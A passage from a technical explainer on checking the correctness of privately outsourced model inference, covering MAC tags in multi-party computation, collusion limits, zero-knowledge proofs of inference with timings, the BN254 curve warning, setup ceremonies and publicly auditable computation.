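Real systems use far larger numbers than 101. With a 64-bit prime, a cheater's guess succeeds about once in 2⁶⁴ (18 billion billion) tries. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), which uses SPDZ to let several parties sign a message jointly, shows how much the size of the prime matters. The signature scheme works with 23-bit numbers, and if the MAC key were that short too, the bound on a cheater's chance would rise to about 1 in 5,500.

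Xue and colleagues put three tags on each value, each with a separate key, and compute modulo 2⁶¹ − 1. They bound the chance of a forgery at about 2⁻¹⁴⁸ over up to 2³² batches of checks. The tags quadruple the size of each share, from 8 bytes to 32.

These figures depend on the modulus being prime. Many inference systems instead compute modulo 2⁶⁴, where simple tags fail, because processors do so natively. To go undetected, a server that adds 2⁶³ to the output must add 2⁶³ times the key to the tag. Modulo 2⁶⁴, that product is 0 if the key is even and 2⁶³ if it is odd, so the server guesses right half the time. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by computing with s extra bits, which lowers the chance of undetected tampering to roughly (s + 1)/2ˢ. With 64 extra bits, its bound is 2⁻⁵⁷.

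Preparing the triples needs its own checks, which can be weaker than the tags. In the 2012 version of SPDZ, the proofs used in this phase had an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Damgård and colleagues could reduce it to 2⁻⁸⁰ by repeating the proofs, which at most doubled the time.

Function secret sharing can also carry tags if the dealer issues keys whose outputs are already tagged. Shark, a two-party system from 2025, works this way, and *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a more compact type of comparison key.

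Genkin and colleagues offer a different defence, which keeps the semi-honest protocol but changes the computation it runs. They rewrite the computation with added randomness, so that an error anywhere inside it has no more effect than an error at the input or output would. A special code then detects tampering with the input and output. With arithmetic modulo a large prime, the rewritten computation is larger by only a constant factor. The chance of failure grows with the number of operations and shrinks as the prime gets larger.

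### Forging tags with a pooled key

If B tells A its key share, 23, A adds its own 17 and knows that the key is 40. The two servers can then return output shares of 22 and 14, with tag shares of 90 and 37. The output is 36 and the tag is 26, so the check passes. This works every time, and a longer key doesn't help, because adding two 64-bit shares is just as easy. Using three tags requires only three additions. The servers could even run a smaller model than the right one, or make up an answer, and tag the result.

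In a system with a dealer, the dealer and one server can do the same. A dealer who prepares tags for the triples knows the key. If the dealer tells A the key, A can add 1 to its output share and 40 to its tag share. The check still passes, even though B follows every step.

The error probabilities above therefore apply only to a server that cheats alone. Under the invented one-in-ten figure from earlier, two organisations would both be willing to collude 1% of the time. That is about 180 quadrillion times the 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of a lucky guess, so almost all the risk of a forged answer would come from collusion.

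### Catching lies with extra shares

With three or more servers, extra shares can expose a false one without any key. Suppose three servers hold the Shamir shares 47, 87 and 26 of the secret 7, with a threshold of one, and send them to the client. If the second server sends 88 instead of 87, the three points no longer lie on a line. The client gets 6 from the first two shares, 7 from the first and third, and 10 from the last two. It can tell that a share is false, but not which one.

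With a fourth server, the client could tell which share is false. The fourth share is 66, and the first, third and fourth points all lie on one line, while no line through the false point passes through more than one of the others. The client can therefore discard the 88 and recover the answer, 7. In general, an answer shared with a polynomial of degree t can be corrected this way if fewer than a third of the servers send false shares. Detecting cheating during the multiplications requires additional checks, because the products lie on a polynomial of twice the degree.

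Two colluding servers can defeat the three-server check. If servers 1 and 2 pool their shares, they can work out the whole line, including the third server's share, 26. They can then choose a different line through that same point and send 14 and 20. The client receives 14, 20 and 26, which lie on a line, so the check passes and the client reads the forged value, 8. The smallest coalition that can read the secret in this system, two servers, can therefore also forge it.

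### Abort, fairness and guaranteed delivery

A check can detect a wrong answer without supplying the right one. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-party protocols, allows for this by defining correctness to mean that either every honest party gets the correct output or the protocol aborts. This is called security with abort. Fairness is a stronger property, under which either all parties learn the output or none do. Guaranteed output delivery is stronger still, and ensures that every honest party gets the correct output whatever the corrupted parties do.

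Security with abort allows a cheating party to learn the output and quit before the others learn it. If the two servers in the example were companies computing a result for themselves, B might send its 14 first. A could then add its 21 to get 35 and disconnect, leaving B without the result. In outsourced inference, the servers don't normally learn the output, so the client's main concern is whether it arrives. If A withholds its 21, the client has only B's 14, which reveals nothing about the answer.

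A corrupted server can force an abort on every query, and De Viti and colleagues list such denial of service as a weakness of most multi-party protocols. Some protocols offer identifiable abort, which exposes at least one cheater when a run stops. The 2012 version of SPDZ stops without identifying a cheater because Damgård and colleagues didn't know how to add this feature while keeping the protocol's complexity proportional to the number of parties.

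Fairness is impossible in general once half the parties may be corrupt. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) showed this for computers that try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages. Suppose there are two parties, and each always has a fallback bit that it would use if the other went silent. The two fallback bits are unrelated at the start and agree at the end, so at some point in between, one party's bit must predict the final result better than the other's. That party can bias the result by quitting when it doesn't like its bit. Adding rounds makes the bias smaller but never removes it.

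A protocol that could compute any function fairly would contradict this. The two parties could use it to toss a coin by each entering a random bit and receiving the sum modulo 2. If one party quit, fairness would ensure that it hadn't learned the sum, so the other could safely toss a coin of its own. This argument rules out a general-purpose fair protocol, but it doesn't apply to some particular functions.

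A protocol can guarantee delivery and keep the answer private only if fewer than half of the servers are corrupted. If n servers must deliver the answer even when any t of them drop out, the shares of any n − t servers must be enough to compute it. When t is at least n − t, t corrupted servers therefore hold enough shares to compute it too. Three Shamir servers can tolerate one dropout, because if server 2 drops out, servers 1 and 3 can recompute its share as (47 + 26) ÷ 2, which is 87 modulo 101.

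An outside helper can get around these limits, but this requires another non-collusion assumption. In the design of Wang and colleagues, the helper knows a random mask on every value, and the computing parties see only masked values. If the output is 35 and its mask is 50, the parties hold 85, and the helper releases the 50 only after the MAC check has passed. Either everyone then learns the output or nobody does. The guarantee covers an adversary that corrupts all but one of the parties, or one that reads the helper's records, but not one that does both, because a party with the helper's masks could uncover every value, as it could with a dealer's.

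A trusted third party can also keep a run going after a server is caught cheating. In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025), each of the n servers' shares also exists in encrypted form. If a server cheats, the third party confirms the accusation and publishes the key that decrypts that server's share, so the others can continue without it. Each exclusion makes one more share public. After n − 1 exclusions, the last server could add its own share to the public ones and read the client's input. The protocol therefore guarantees an output only with up to n − 2 corrupted servers, and with n − 1 it aborts instead.

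### What survives at each level of corruption

The table shows the best that a protocol without an outside helper can offer when servers may be malicious, provided the designer chose it for that level of corruption.

| Corrupted servers | Input stays private | Right answer or abort | Fairness | Guaranteed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All but one (two or more servers) | Yes | Yes, unless a cheater guesses the key | Not in general | No |
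| All | No | Not from checks among the servers | No | No |

The first row never applies to two-server systems, because one corrupted server is half of the total. If a third or more of the servers may be corrupt, getting everything in that row also requires a reliable way for each server to broadcast a message to all the others. Without it, a corrupted server could send different messages to different servers.

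A designer has to choose between the first two rows, because if two of three servers can finish a run when the third disappears, two corrupted servers can also read the answer without the third. Designers who want protection against a corrupt majority therefore accept that a run may abort. Wang, Chang and colleagues list MD-ML and MD-SONIC, two recent inference systems with malicious security against a dishonest majority, as offering only abort.

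The table doesn't apply to semi-honest protocols, the kind that most private-inference systems use, because a single server can change their answers undetected.

### A guarantee for honest servers

The definition of correctness applies only to honest parties, and in outsourced inference the client isn't a party. If every server is corrupt, no honest parties remain, so the definition is satisfied whatever answer the client receives.

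The client therefore depends on at least one honest server to run the check and withhold its share if the check fails. *Synopsis* (2025) describes a system that lets journalists query trends in private messages and protects against any coalition of servers and users as long as one server remains uncorrupted. Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that homomorphic secret sharing, in which a client hands a computation to a group of servers, keeps the input private under the same condition. Their scheme adds a separate verification feature so that the output is correct even if all the servers are corrupt.

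Even with an honest server, a check among the servers doesn't cover the last step, when they send their output shares to the client. A could take part honestly in the check and then send the client 22 instead of 21. To catch this, the servers can send the client their shares of the output, the tag and a key used only for that query. The client adds up each set of shares to get 35, 87 and 40, and checks that 40 × 35 is 87 modulo 101. If A alone changed its output share, it would have to guess the key to pass the check.

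If both servers are corrupt, this check is useless, because the client learns the key from the servers it is trying to check. They can replace the key with 1, which makes every number its own tag, and send shares that add up to an output of 36 and a tag of 36. A client that had chosen the key itself and kept it secret could catch them.

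## Soundness in proof systems and what it leaves out

Even if every server is corrupt, a client can catch a false answer by testing it with a secret that the servers don't have. Proof systems use this idea. The prover, the machine or organisation that does the computation, sends an answer with evidence that it is right. The verifier tests the evidence using random numbers that the prover can't predict. For a hosted language model, the prover is normally the company that runs it and the verifier is the client.

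### A guarantee that covers every prover

A proof system has soundness error ε if, for every false statement and every prover strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε. The probability comes from the verifier's random choices, so the bound holds whatever the prover knows or intends. A companion property, completeness, ensures that the verifier accepts a true statement from a prover that follows the rules.

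Soundness holds however many parties collude to deceive the verifier. Ten companies that pool their records and coordinate a false claim are mathematically one prover running a longer program, and the bound ε already covers every program. The multi-party guarantee also covers every strategy, but only for coalitions of at most t servers.

A check for matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows where the soundness guarantee comes from. Suppose a client wants the product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], which is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and a dishonest prover returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The client draws a random vector r with entries from 0 to 100 and compares Cr with A(Br) modulo 101.

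With r = (10, 20), B times r is (170, 230), which is (69, 28) modulo 101, and A times that is (24, 16). The claimed product times r is (24, 36), so the client rejects it. The second entries differ by 20, which is the error of 1 multiplied by the second entry of r. The client would miss the error only if that entry of r were 0, which happens with probability 1/101.

No other false product has a better than 1 in 101 chance of passing the check. A false product has an error in at least one row, and the check misses it only if the errors in that row, multiplied by the entries of r, sum to zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, only one of the 101 possible values for the entry that multiplies a given error makes the sum zero. The client can reduce the chance further by repeating the check or using a larger prime.

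The MAC check from the previous section also misses a lone cheater with probability 1/101, but the servers hold its key. Here the client holds r and keeps it secret until the prover has answered. If the prover learned r = (10, 20) early, it could return 41 and 51 in the bottom row instead of 43 and 50. The check would pass because the two errors, −2 × 10 and 1 × 20, cancel. The check still works if the prover colludes with anyone except the client or whoever controls the client's machine.

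In *Crowd Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and End-to-end Verifiable Multiparty Computation*, Baldimtsi, Kiayias and colleagues consider an adversary that controls the users' own devices as well as the servers. They treat people as poor sources of randomness, so an adversary has a fair chance of guessing any one user's challenge. Their method combines a few random bits from each member of a crowd and works only if enough of the crowd is honest. This again requires a limit on the number of corrupt participants, this time among the verifiers.

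Freivalds' check also takes little computation. Multiplying a 128-by-768 matrix by a 768-by-768 one, as in the earlier Transformer example, takes about 75 million multiplications, while checking the product takes about 0.8 million.

### From one product to a whole model

A client can't apply this check to a company's language model without the weights, which the company wants to keep secret, and every layer's activations. The check also doesn't cover nonlinear steps such as softmax. Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) systems fill these gaps with zero-knowledge proofs that a stated model produced a stated output.

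The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. *NanoZK* (2026) describes the remaining steps for a Transformer. The company runs the model, publishes a 32-byte hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and then proves each layer's computation separately. The hashes link neighbouring layers, so the company can't prove layer 5 using numbers that differ from layer 4's output. The client checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model and accepts the answer only if every proof passes.

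A model with 32 layers needs 34 proofs: one per layer, one for turning tokens into numbers, and one for turning numbers back into tokens. A wrong answer requires at least one false step, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 34 times the soundness error of a single proof. Up to 34 machines can work on the proofs at the same time, and each proof is only a few kilobytes.

Within a layer, many systems handle matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which uses randomness much as Freivalds did. The verifier's random challenges reduce a claim about a very long sum to an easily checked claim about one point. For nonlinear functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

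The proof is zero-knowledge if it passes the simulation test that defines privacy in multi-party computation. Here, the zero-knowledge property protects the company's secrets from the client.

### What a proof costs

Proving takes much longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed the DeepProve software on three sizes of GPT-2, with 16-token texts and 32 processor threads. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a system for proving facts about training, but its timings are for a forward pass, the same computation as inference, over 512 tokens, and they count only the operations that its proof covers.

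| Model | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Medium, 16 tokens | 222 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
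| 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

The rows are hard to compare because they differ in text length, hardware and coverage, but within single papers, proving time grew more slowly than model size or text length. In *zkLLMPoT*, a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long to prove. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by about 1.8. Even so, a client would wait about two minutes for a proof covering a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than today's leading systems.

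Softmax alone took 56 to 64% of the proving time for the four smaller models in *zkLLMPoT*. Proving the weight matrices, which hold most of the parameters, took only 4 to 6 seconds. Nonlinear steps also account for most of the overhead in private inference.

The client does less work than the prover. The zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B is 183 kB, and the client can verify it in 2.4 seconds without the weights.

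*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a much faster scheme that checks only a sample of the run. The company commits to every activation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along a path through the network. The evidence is about 3.4 MB, and the client verifies it in 12 milliseconds. Sampling weakens soundness, because a company that falsifies only a small part of the run may go undetected. If one in a hundred possible checks would expose the falsification, a single random check misses it 99% of the time, and 500 independent checks all miss it 0.7% of the time.

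### The prover reads the prompt

Soundness does not protect the client's privacy. A zkML company must run the model to prove the run, and it usually does so on the plaintext prompt. *NanoZK* lists the input among the prover's own data, next to the weights. In a two-server system, by contrast, the prompt stays private if the servers keep their shares apart. Several servers can also produce a proof jointly from shares of the prompt, but the client then depends again on the servers keeping those shares separate.

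The client must also check that the proof is about its own prompt. If the proof hides the input from the verifier too, it shows only that the model gives this output for some input, so a company could answer an easier prompt and still produce a valid proof. To rule this out, the client has to compute the commitment to its prompt itself and compare it with the one in the proof.

Soundness covers which model ran and on what input, but not whether the model is good or its answer is true. For example, a proof can be valid even if the model gives bad medical advice.

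### When a commitment has two openings

The definition at the start of this section covers every prover, but short proofs are usually sound only against provers with a feasible amount of computing power. Cryptographers call such proofs "arguments". The weak point is often the commitment, which a prover with enough computing power could break.

Many systems build commitments from elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them. Adding five copies of a point G gives 5G. On the curves used in practice, nobody can feasibly work out which multiple of G another point H is. Finding that multiple is called the discrete logarithm problem. To commit to the weight 5, the company picks a random number, say 10, and publishes the point 5G + 10H.

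Suppose H is 3G, so the published point is 35G. A company that discovered this relationship could later claim that the weight was 8 and the random number 9, because 8 + 3 × 9 is also 35. It could commit to one model, wait for the verifier's challenges, and then choose weights that make the check pass.

On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation cast doubt on this assumption, warning that the popular curve BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against attackers without quantum computers. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that many applications use the curve for SNARKs, the most common kind of short proof. One is Tornado Cash, which uses proofs to hide the source of payments and held about $444 million in its pools. Drake said that one forged proof could drain it and that attacks were within reach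 of well-resourced adversaries. The Foundation reported no theft and described no working attack, according to EconoTimes' *Tornado Cash Users Move Ether After BN254 Security Warning* (2026).

The warning came a day after Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected systems. The New York Times then reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays that Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated the finding in November. One of the newspaper's sources said the weakness seemed to affect only a weaker version. The newspaper couldn't determine how severe it was, and the affected curves remain unclear.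 The timing suggests a link with BN254, but the companies have not confirmed one.

The warning matters for zkML, whatever prompted it, because EZKL, an open-source toolkit for proving model outputs, was built on BN254. A proof on that curve no longer rules out a lie by a prover with large resources. zkLLM uses a different curve, BLS12-381, which Ethereum's validators also use for their signatures. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. But according to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin says that the validators' cryptography is no longer comfortably safe, and the network's roadmap is shifting towards hashes.

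Proofs built from hash functions don't depend on elliptic curves, but their designers often choose settings using unproved conjectures about how well a check catches near misses, and mathematicians have disproved some of those conjectures. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* warns that settings now rated at 100 bits of security, meaning that a forgery should take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, may need revising again. The Ethereum Foundation responded by setting a target of 128 bits by the end of 2026.

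### Secrets left over from the setup

In the toy commitment, the company could also learn the 3 without solving a hard problem if it had chosen H itself. A simple commitment prevents this by deriving H from a public hash. Many systems with very short proofs can't do this, because they need public values with a special structure that someone has to compute from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs.

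Designers therefore split the job of choosing the secret number among many people in a setup ceremony. One participant might pick 6 and publish 6G, and the next might pick 51 and multiply that point by it, which gives 306G, or 3G on the toy curve. Neither knows that the secret is 3 unless they combine their numbers. The proofs are safe if at least one participant deletes their number.

A trusted setup ceremony stays secure even if all but one of its participants collude, and this non-collusion assumption is much easier to satisfy than the one behind two-server inference. Participants need their secrets only once, so they can destroy them before anyone relies on the result. Clients can take part, along with many other people. Ethereum's 2023 ceremony collected more than 140,000 contributions.

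A setup ceremony can fail even if every participant is honest. In 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, discovered that the transcript of Zcash's ceremony included values that should have been left out. Anyone with the transcript could have used them to forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. The participants had correctly followed a published method that contained a mistake. The company fixed the flaw before disclosing it in 2019 and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

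The same dependence can affect multi-party protocols that attach proofs for outside auditors. Baldimtsi and colleagues point out that the auditable protocol of Baum and colleagues gives no guarantee about the output if an adversary has subverted the public string from the setup.

### Replacing the verifier's coin tosses

In Freivalds' check, the client waits for the answer and then sends a random vector. Most deployed proofs remove this exchange through the Fiat-Shamir transform, in which the prover computes the challenge itself by hashing everything it has claimed so far. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check later. Since the output of a good hash function looks random, the prover shouldn't be able to control the challenge.

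If the proof is a single message, the prover can retry in private. Suppose Freivalds' check modulo 101 took its random vector from a hash of the claimed product. A dishonest prover could then hash one false product after another until one passed, which would take about 101 attempts. A live client would reject the first failure and become suspicious. An error of 2⁻⁶⁴ is therefore small enough for a live check but too large for a hashed one, because Bitcoin miners together compute more than 2⁶⁴ hashes every second. This is why designers of these proofs aim for 100 or 128 bits.

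The transform fails if the programmer leaves a required value out of the hash. Suppose the prover derives r from A and B but not from the claimed product. It then knows r = (10, 20) before making the claim and can return 41 and 51 as before. In 2022, the security firm Trail of Bits reported this kind of mistake in several open-source proof libraries, including SnarkJS and gnark, and named it Frozen Heart.

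Including everything in the hash doesn't remove all the risk. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard kind of proof system in which the hashing was correct. They could prove false outputs for a program they designed that computes the proof system's own hash function. The attack needs a specially designed program, so a client has most reason to worry when the prover wrote the program.

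### Checks missing from the code

A proof system turns a program into equations, and soundness covers only those equations. For a ReLU, the equations might require the output to equal the input times a selector, which should be 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If the programmer forgets to require that the selector be 0 or 1, a prover with the input 35 can set the selector to 3, and the verifier will accept an output of 105, which is 4 modulo 101, because every equation holds.

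Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a bug in OpenVM, a system that proves that a program ran correctly. One of its libraries accepted a value from the prover without checking it properly, so a malicious prover could forge any pairing equality, the type of equation that verifiers for many kinds of short proof check last. An AI auditor found the bug, people confirmed it, and OpenVM has fixed it. The underlying proof system was sound, and the bug exposed only programs that used the library.

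AhnLab's *Gnark Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-57801)* covers another missing check, in gnark, that made signatures malleable, so someone could turn one valid signature into another. The verifier's code can also be wrong. Sanso (2025), in *CVE-2025-30147*, reports a faulty test of curve points in Besu, one of the programs that run the Ethereum network. The fault was in the code for the operations that Ethereum uses to verify proofs on BN254.

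### Opposite weak points

A break in elliptic curves would not expose the company's weights. In the toy commitment, the point 35G is consistent with the weight 5 and the random number 10, with 8 and 9, with 2 and 11, and with one random number for every other possible weight, so even someone with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the weight from it. But a commitment that hides a value this well must have more than one opening, so only the difficulty of finding another one stops the company from cheating.

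Additive and Shamir sharing both give the client's prompt information-theoretic secrecy, but the client depends entirely on the servers not colluding. The table compares a two-server system that uses MACs with a company that proves it computed its answers correctly.

| Event | Two servers with shares and tags | One company with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| One server, or the company, cheats alone | Input stays hidden, and the check almost always catches a false answer | Company already knows the input, and the check almost always catches a false answer |
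| Everyone running the computation colludes | Input exposed, and false answers pass | No change |
| Someone breaks the elliptic curve in use | Shares themselves stay hidden | False answers can pass if the proof relies on that curve |
| The dealer or the setup leaks its secrets to a cheater | Input exposed, and false answers pass | False answers can pass |

The client sends its shares to the servers over the internet, and many encrypted connections still rely on elliptic curves for key exchange. An eavesdropper who recorded both connections and later broke both keys would have both shares, 60 and 48, and could read the prompt even if the servers never colluded. According to Slashdot, US officials fear that China could decrypt data it has stolen over the past 15 years or so. Encrypting the connections with the new post-quantum standards would address this, and Anthropic says that the recent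 findings don't affect those standards.

Other parts of a secret-sharing system have their own assumptions. Keys for function secret sharing usually rely on AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a better attack on a shortened version of AES, but the attack affects no production system. Servers that generate triples with homomorphic encryption mostly rely on lattice problems, which belong to a different branch of mathematics from elliptic curves. Anthropic published papers on lattice problems in late 2026, and Tangermann (2026) writes in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* that they raised concerns about methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

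Soundness and privacy also have to last for different lengths of time. A proof needs to resist forgery only until the client has checked it, so an answer that a client verified in 2024 is no less reliable if someone learns to forge proofs in 2026. A prompt stays at risk for as long as the servers keep their records.

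## Computations whose correctness survives full collusion

Proof systems usually leave the prompt visible to the company that runs the model. Secret sharing hides the prompt from each server, but colluding servers can agree on a false answer. Publicly auditable computation combines the two methods. The servers compute on shares and also produce a record that anyone can use to check the answer, even if every server was corrupt.

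Baum and colleagues had elections and auctions in mind, where a few servers process many people's inputs and outsiders want to check the result. In private inference, the client would normally do the checking.

### Repeating the run on commitments

Baum and colleagues extend SPDZ, in which the servers share a MAC key, by adding a public commitment to every secret value. These commitments can be added together in the same way as shares. Baldimtsi and colleagues explain that an auditor can therefore repeat the servers' steps on the commitments without learning the values.

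In the worked example, the servers multiply 7 by 5 using a Beaver triple. Suppose each of the five secret values has a commitment made from two public points, G and H, on a toy elliptic curve with 101 points. The servers hold shares of both the values and the random numbers used in the commitments.

| Value | Number | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 7 | 4 | 7G + 4H |
| Weight w | 5 | 10 | 5G + 10H |
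| Random a | 20 | 2 | 20G + 2H |
| Random b | 30 | 3 | 30G + 3H |
| Product c = ab | 95 | 6 | 95G + 6H |

The auditor sees each commitment as a single point and can't tell which numbers went into it. During the run, the servers open d = x − a, which is 88, and publish it with its random number, 4 − 2 = 2. The auditor subtracts the point for a from the point for x and confirms that the result is 88G + 2H. The same check works for e = w − b, which is 76 and has the random number 7.

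The auditor then applies the Beaver formula to the points, adding the point for c, 88 times the point for b, 76 times the point for a, and 88 × 76 times G. The total is 35G + 18H. The servers must produce an answer and a random number that match this point, and honest servers will produce 35 and 18. If the answer is private, the servers can send the client shares of both numbers instead of publishing them.

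To pass off 36 as the answer, the servers would need another random number that gives the same point. Pooling their shares doesn't give them one, because they would still have to find which multiple of G equals H. If they discovered that H is 3G, as in the toy example from the previous section, they could publish 36 with the random number 85 and pass the audit. The audit therefore replaces the assumption that the servers don't collude with the assumption that this multiple is hard to find on the curve.

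The audit must also cover the triples. If the servers had committed to 96 instead of 95 for c, every later step would pass the audit and the answer would be 36. The servers therefore have to prove that each triple is correct, which they can do before the input arrives. As with a zkML proof, the client also has to make or check the commitment to its own prompt.

The online phase, which starts once the input arrives, takes about twice as much work as in SPDZ. This roughly matches the example, where each server handles a share of a random number alongside every share of a value. The auditor's work is a bigger obstacle for machine learning because it grows with the computation. For the earlier product of a 128-by-768 matrix and a 768-by-768 matrix, the formula requires about 151 million multiplications of a point by a number.

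Baum and Zok (2026), in *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head*, replace two parts of the 2014 scheme. The preparation phase, which relied on computationally heavy lattice-based cryptography, can now use any protocol for oblivious linear evaluation, in which one party learns the value of another's secret linear function at a point without revealing the point. The commitments now use only hash functions, so a break in elliptic-curve cryptography wouldn't let the servers forge an answer.

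If the system has a dealer, a public record can also let the dealer learn a private input without colluding. In an ordinary run, only the servers see d = 88, so a dealer who knows a = 20 needs a server's help to find x. Once the servers publish d, the dealer can compute x as 88 + 20 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101.

### A short proof made from shares

Schoenmakers and Veeningen pursued the same goal under the name universally verifiable computation. According to Baldimtsi and colleagues, Schoenmakers and Veeningen's security argument treats a hash function as if it returned truly random numbers, and doesn't cover clients whose devices are corrupt. Veeningen later replaced the long record with a SNARK, which needed a trusted setup for each program, so even a bug fix would have required another setup ceremony.

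*Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that needs one setup ceremony for all programs up to a fixed size, instead of one per program. Clients post commitments to their inputs on a bulletin board, a public log that could be a blockchain. The servers compute on shares, then post the output and a proof, which an auditor checks against the commitments.

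In a test with 32 servers and a computation of just over a million constraints (the equations that a proof covers), the servers took 678 seconds to make the proof. The proof was about 1.5 kB long, and an auditor could check it in under 40 milliseconds. An auction with 125 bidders took about four minutes, including 20 seconds for the proof, which made the auction about 10% longer than it would have been without one.

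Proving a neural network's computation would take far longer. The matrix product above has about 75 million multiplications, so with one constraint for each, the proof would take about 14 hours at the same rate. Proof systems for machine learning avoid much of this work by checking whole matrix products with random challenges.

*Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Ozdemir and Boneh, 2022) explains how servers can make a proof without reconstructing the secret, by running the prover's program as a multi-party computation. Proving is thousands of times slower than the computation it covers, and multi-party computation typically adds another factor of thousands, so combining them directly could be millions of times slower than the original computation.

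Most of a prover's work, however, consists of multiplying secret numbers by public points and adding up the results, which each server can do alone on its shares. In the worked example, server A holds 60 and server B holds 48 as shares of 7. A computes 60G and B computes 48G, which add up to 108G, or 7G on the toy curve. The servers have computed the secret part of a commitment to 7 without exchanging their shares. The other main task, the Fourier transform, also multiplies secret numbers by public ones and adds the results, so it needs no messages either.

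Ozdemir and Boneh rank Groth16 as the easiest proof system to adapt to this method. Plonk requires the servers to multiply long chains of secret numbers, which adds traffic between them. Fractal relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, but its proof size and checking time grow in proportion to the number of servers.

Over a 3-gigabit-per-second connection, a group of servers with a malicious minority made a proof in about the same time as a single prover. Protecting against malicious behavior by all but one of the servers doubled the time, because that version uses SPDZ's tags and each server does its work once on the value and once on the tag. On slower networks, traffic between the servers takes up most of the time. These figures cover only the proof. In private inference, the servers must first run the model on shares to compute the numbers that the proof covers.

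Under their security definition, no group of provers, however large, can prove a false statement, but the data stays hidden only if at most t provers collude. Even within that limit, a cheating prover can change its own part of the data and learn whether the combined data is still valid.

*Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends the method by distributing all the work of making the proof and adding security against malicious servers. *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (Alghazwi, Bontekoe and colleagues, 2024) extends it by making joint proofs modular, so that servers can prove parts of a computation separately and link the proofs through commitments.

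### When devices and the setup are corrupt too

The schemes above still depend on the client's own device to commit to the right input, and many also need an honest setup. Baldimtsi and colleagues assume neither and rely instead on random bits that the users supply, but this makes the guarantee only approximate.

Suppose each user supplies three random bits, and a corrupt device can falsify its owner's input undetected if it guesses the bits. One falsified input would escape detection one time in eight, but 20 would all escape only about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. An adversary can therefore expect to change a few inputs undetected, but not many.

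Whether a few false inputs matter depends on the function. In an election, each one changes a candidate's total by at most one vote. But if the servers report only whether the number of yes votes is odd or even, a single false vote reverses the result. Baldimtsi and colleagues prove that their guarantee can be no tighter than the function allows, and suggest applying it to voting, statistics and training classifiers.

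This method is a poor fit for a client who sends a prompt to a language model. The client is the only user, so no one else adds randomness, and changing one word of a prompt can change the whole answer. The client could check the commitment on a second device, as some electronic voting schemes allow, but would then have to trust that device.

### Audits for machine learning

Wang and colleagues' system for linear machine learning uses public commitments that let outsiders verify which servers cheated. A third party helps the servers continue after one of them cheats. The commitments rely on lattice problems and need only additions and multiplications, which makes them much faster than elliptic-curve commitments in this setting.

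Wang and colleagues tested the protocol with three servers on a small neural network whose only nonlinear step is squaring. It took 0.227 seconds per input, more than 60 times as long as a version of SPDZ, which took 0.0036. On a breast cancer classifier with 30 input features, it took 0.077 seconds compared with about 0.005. It was faster than the other protocols when the servers were in three different US regions, taking 0.018 seconds on a dataset of flower measurements compared with about 0.36. The 0.018 figure is an average over a large batch of inputs, so a client with a single query would wait longer.

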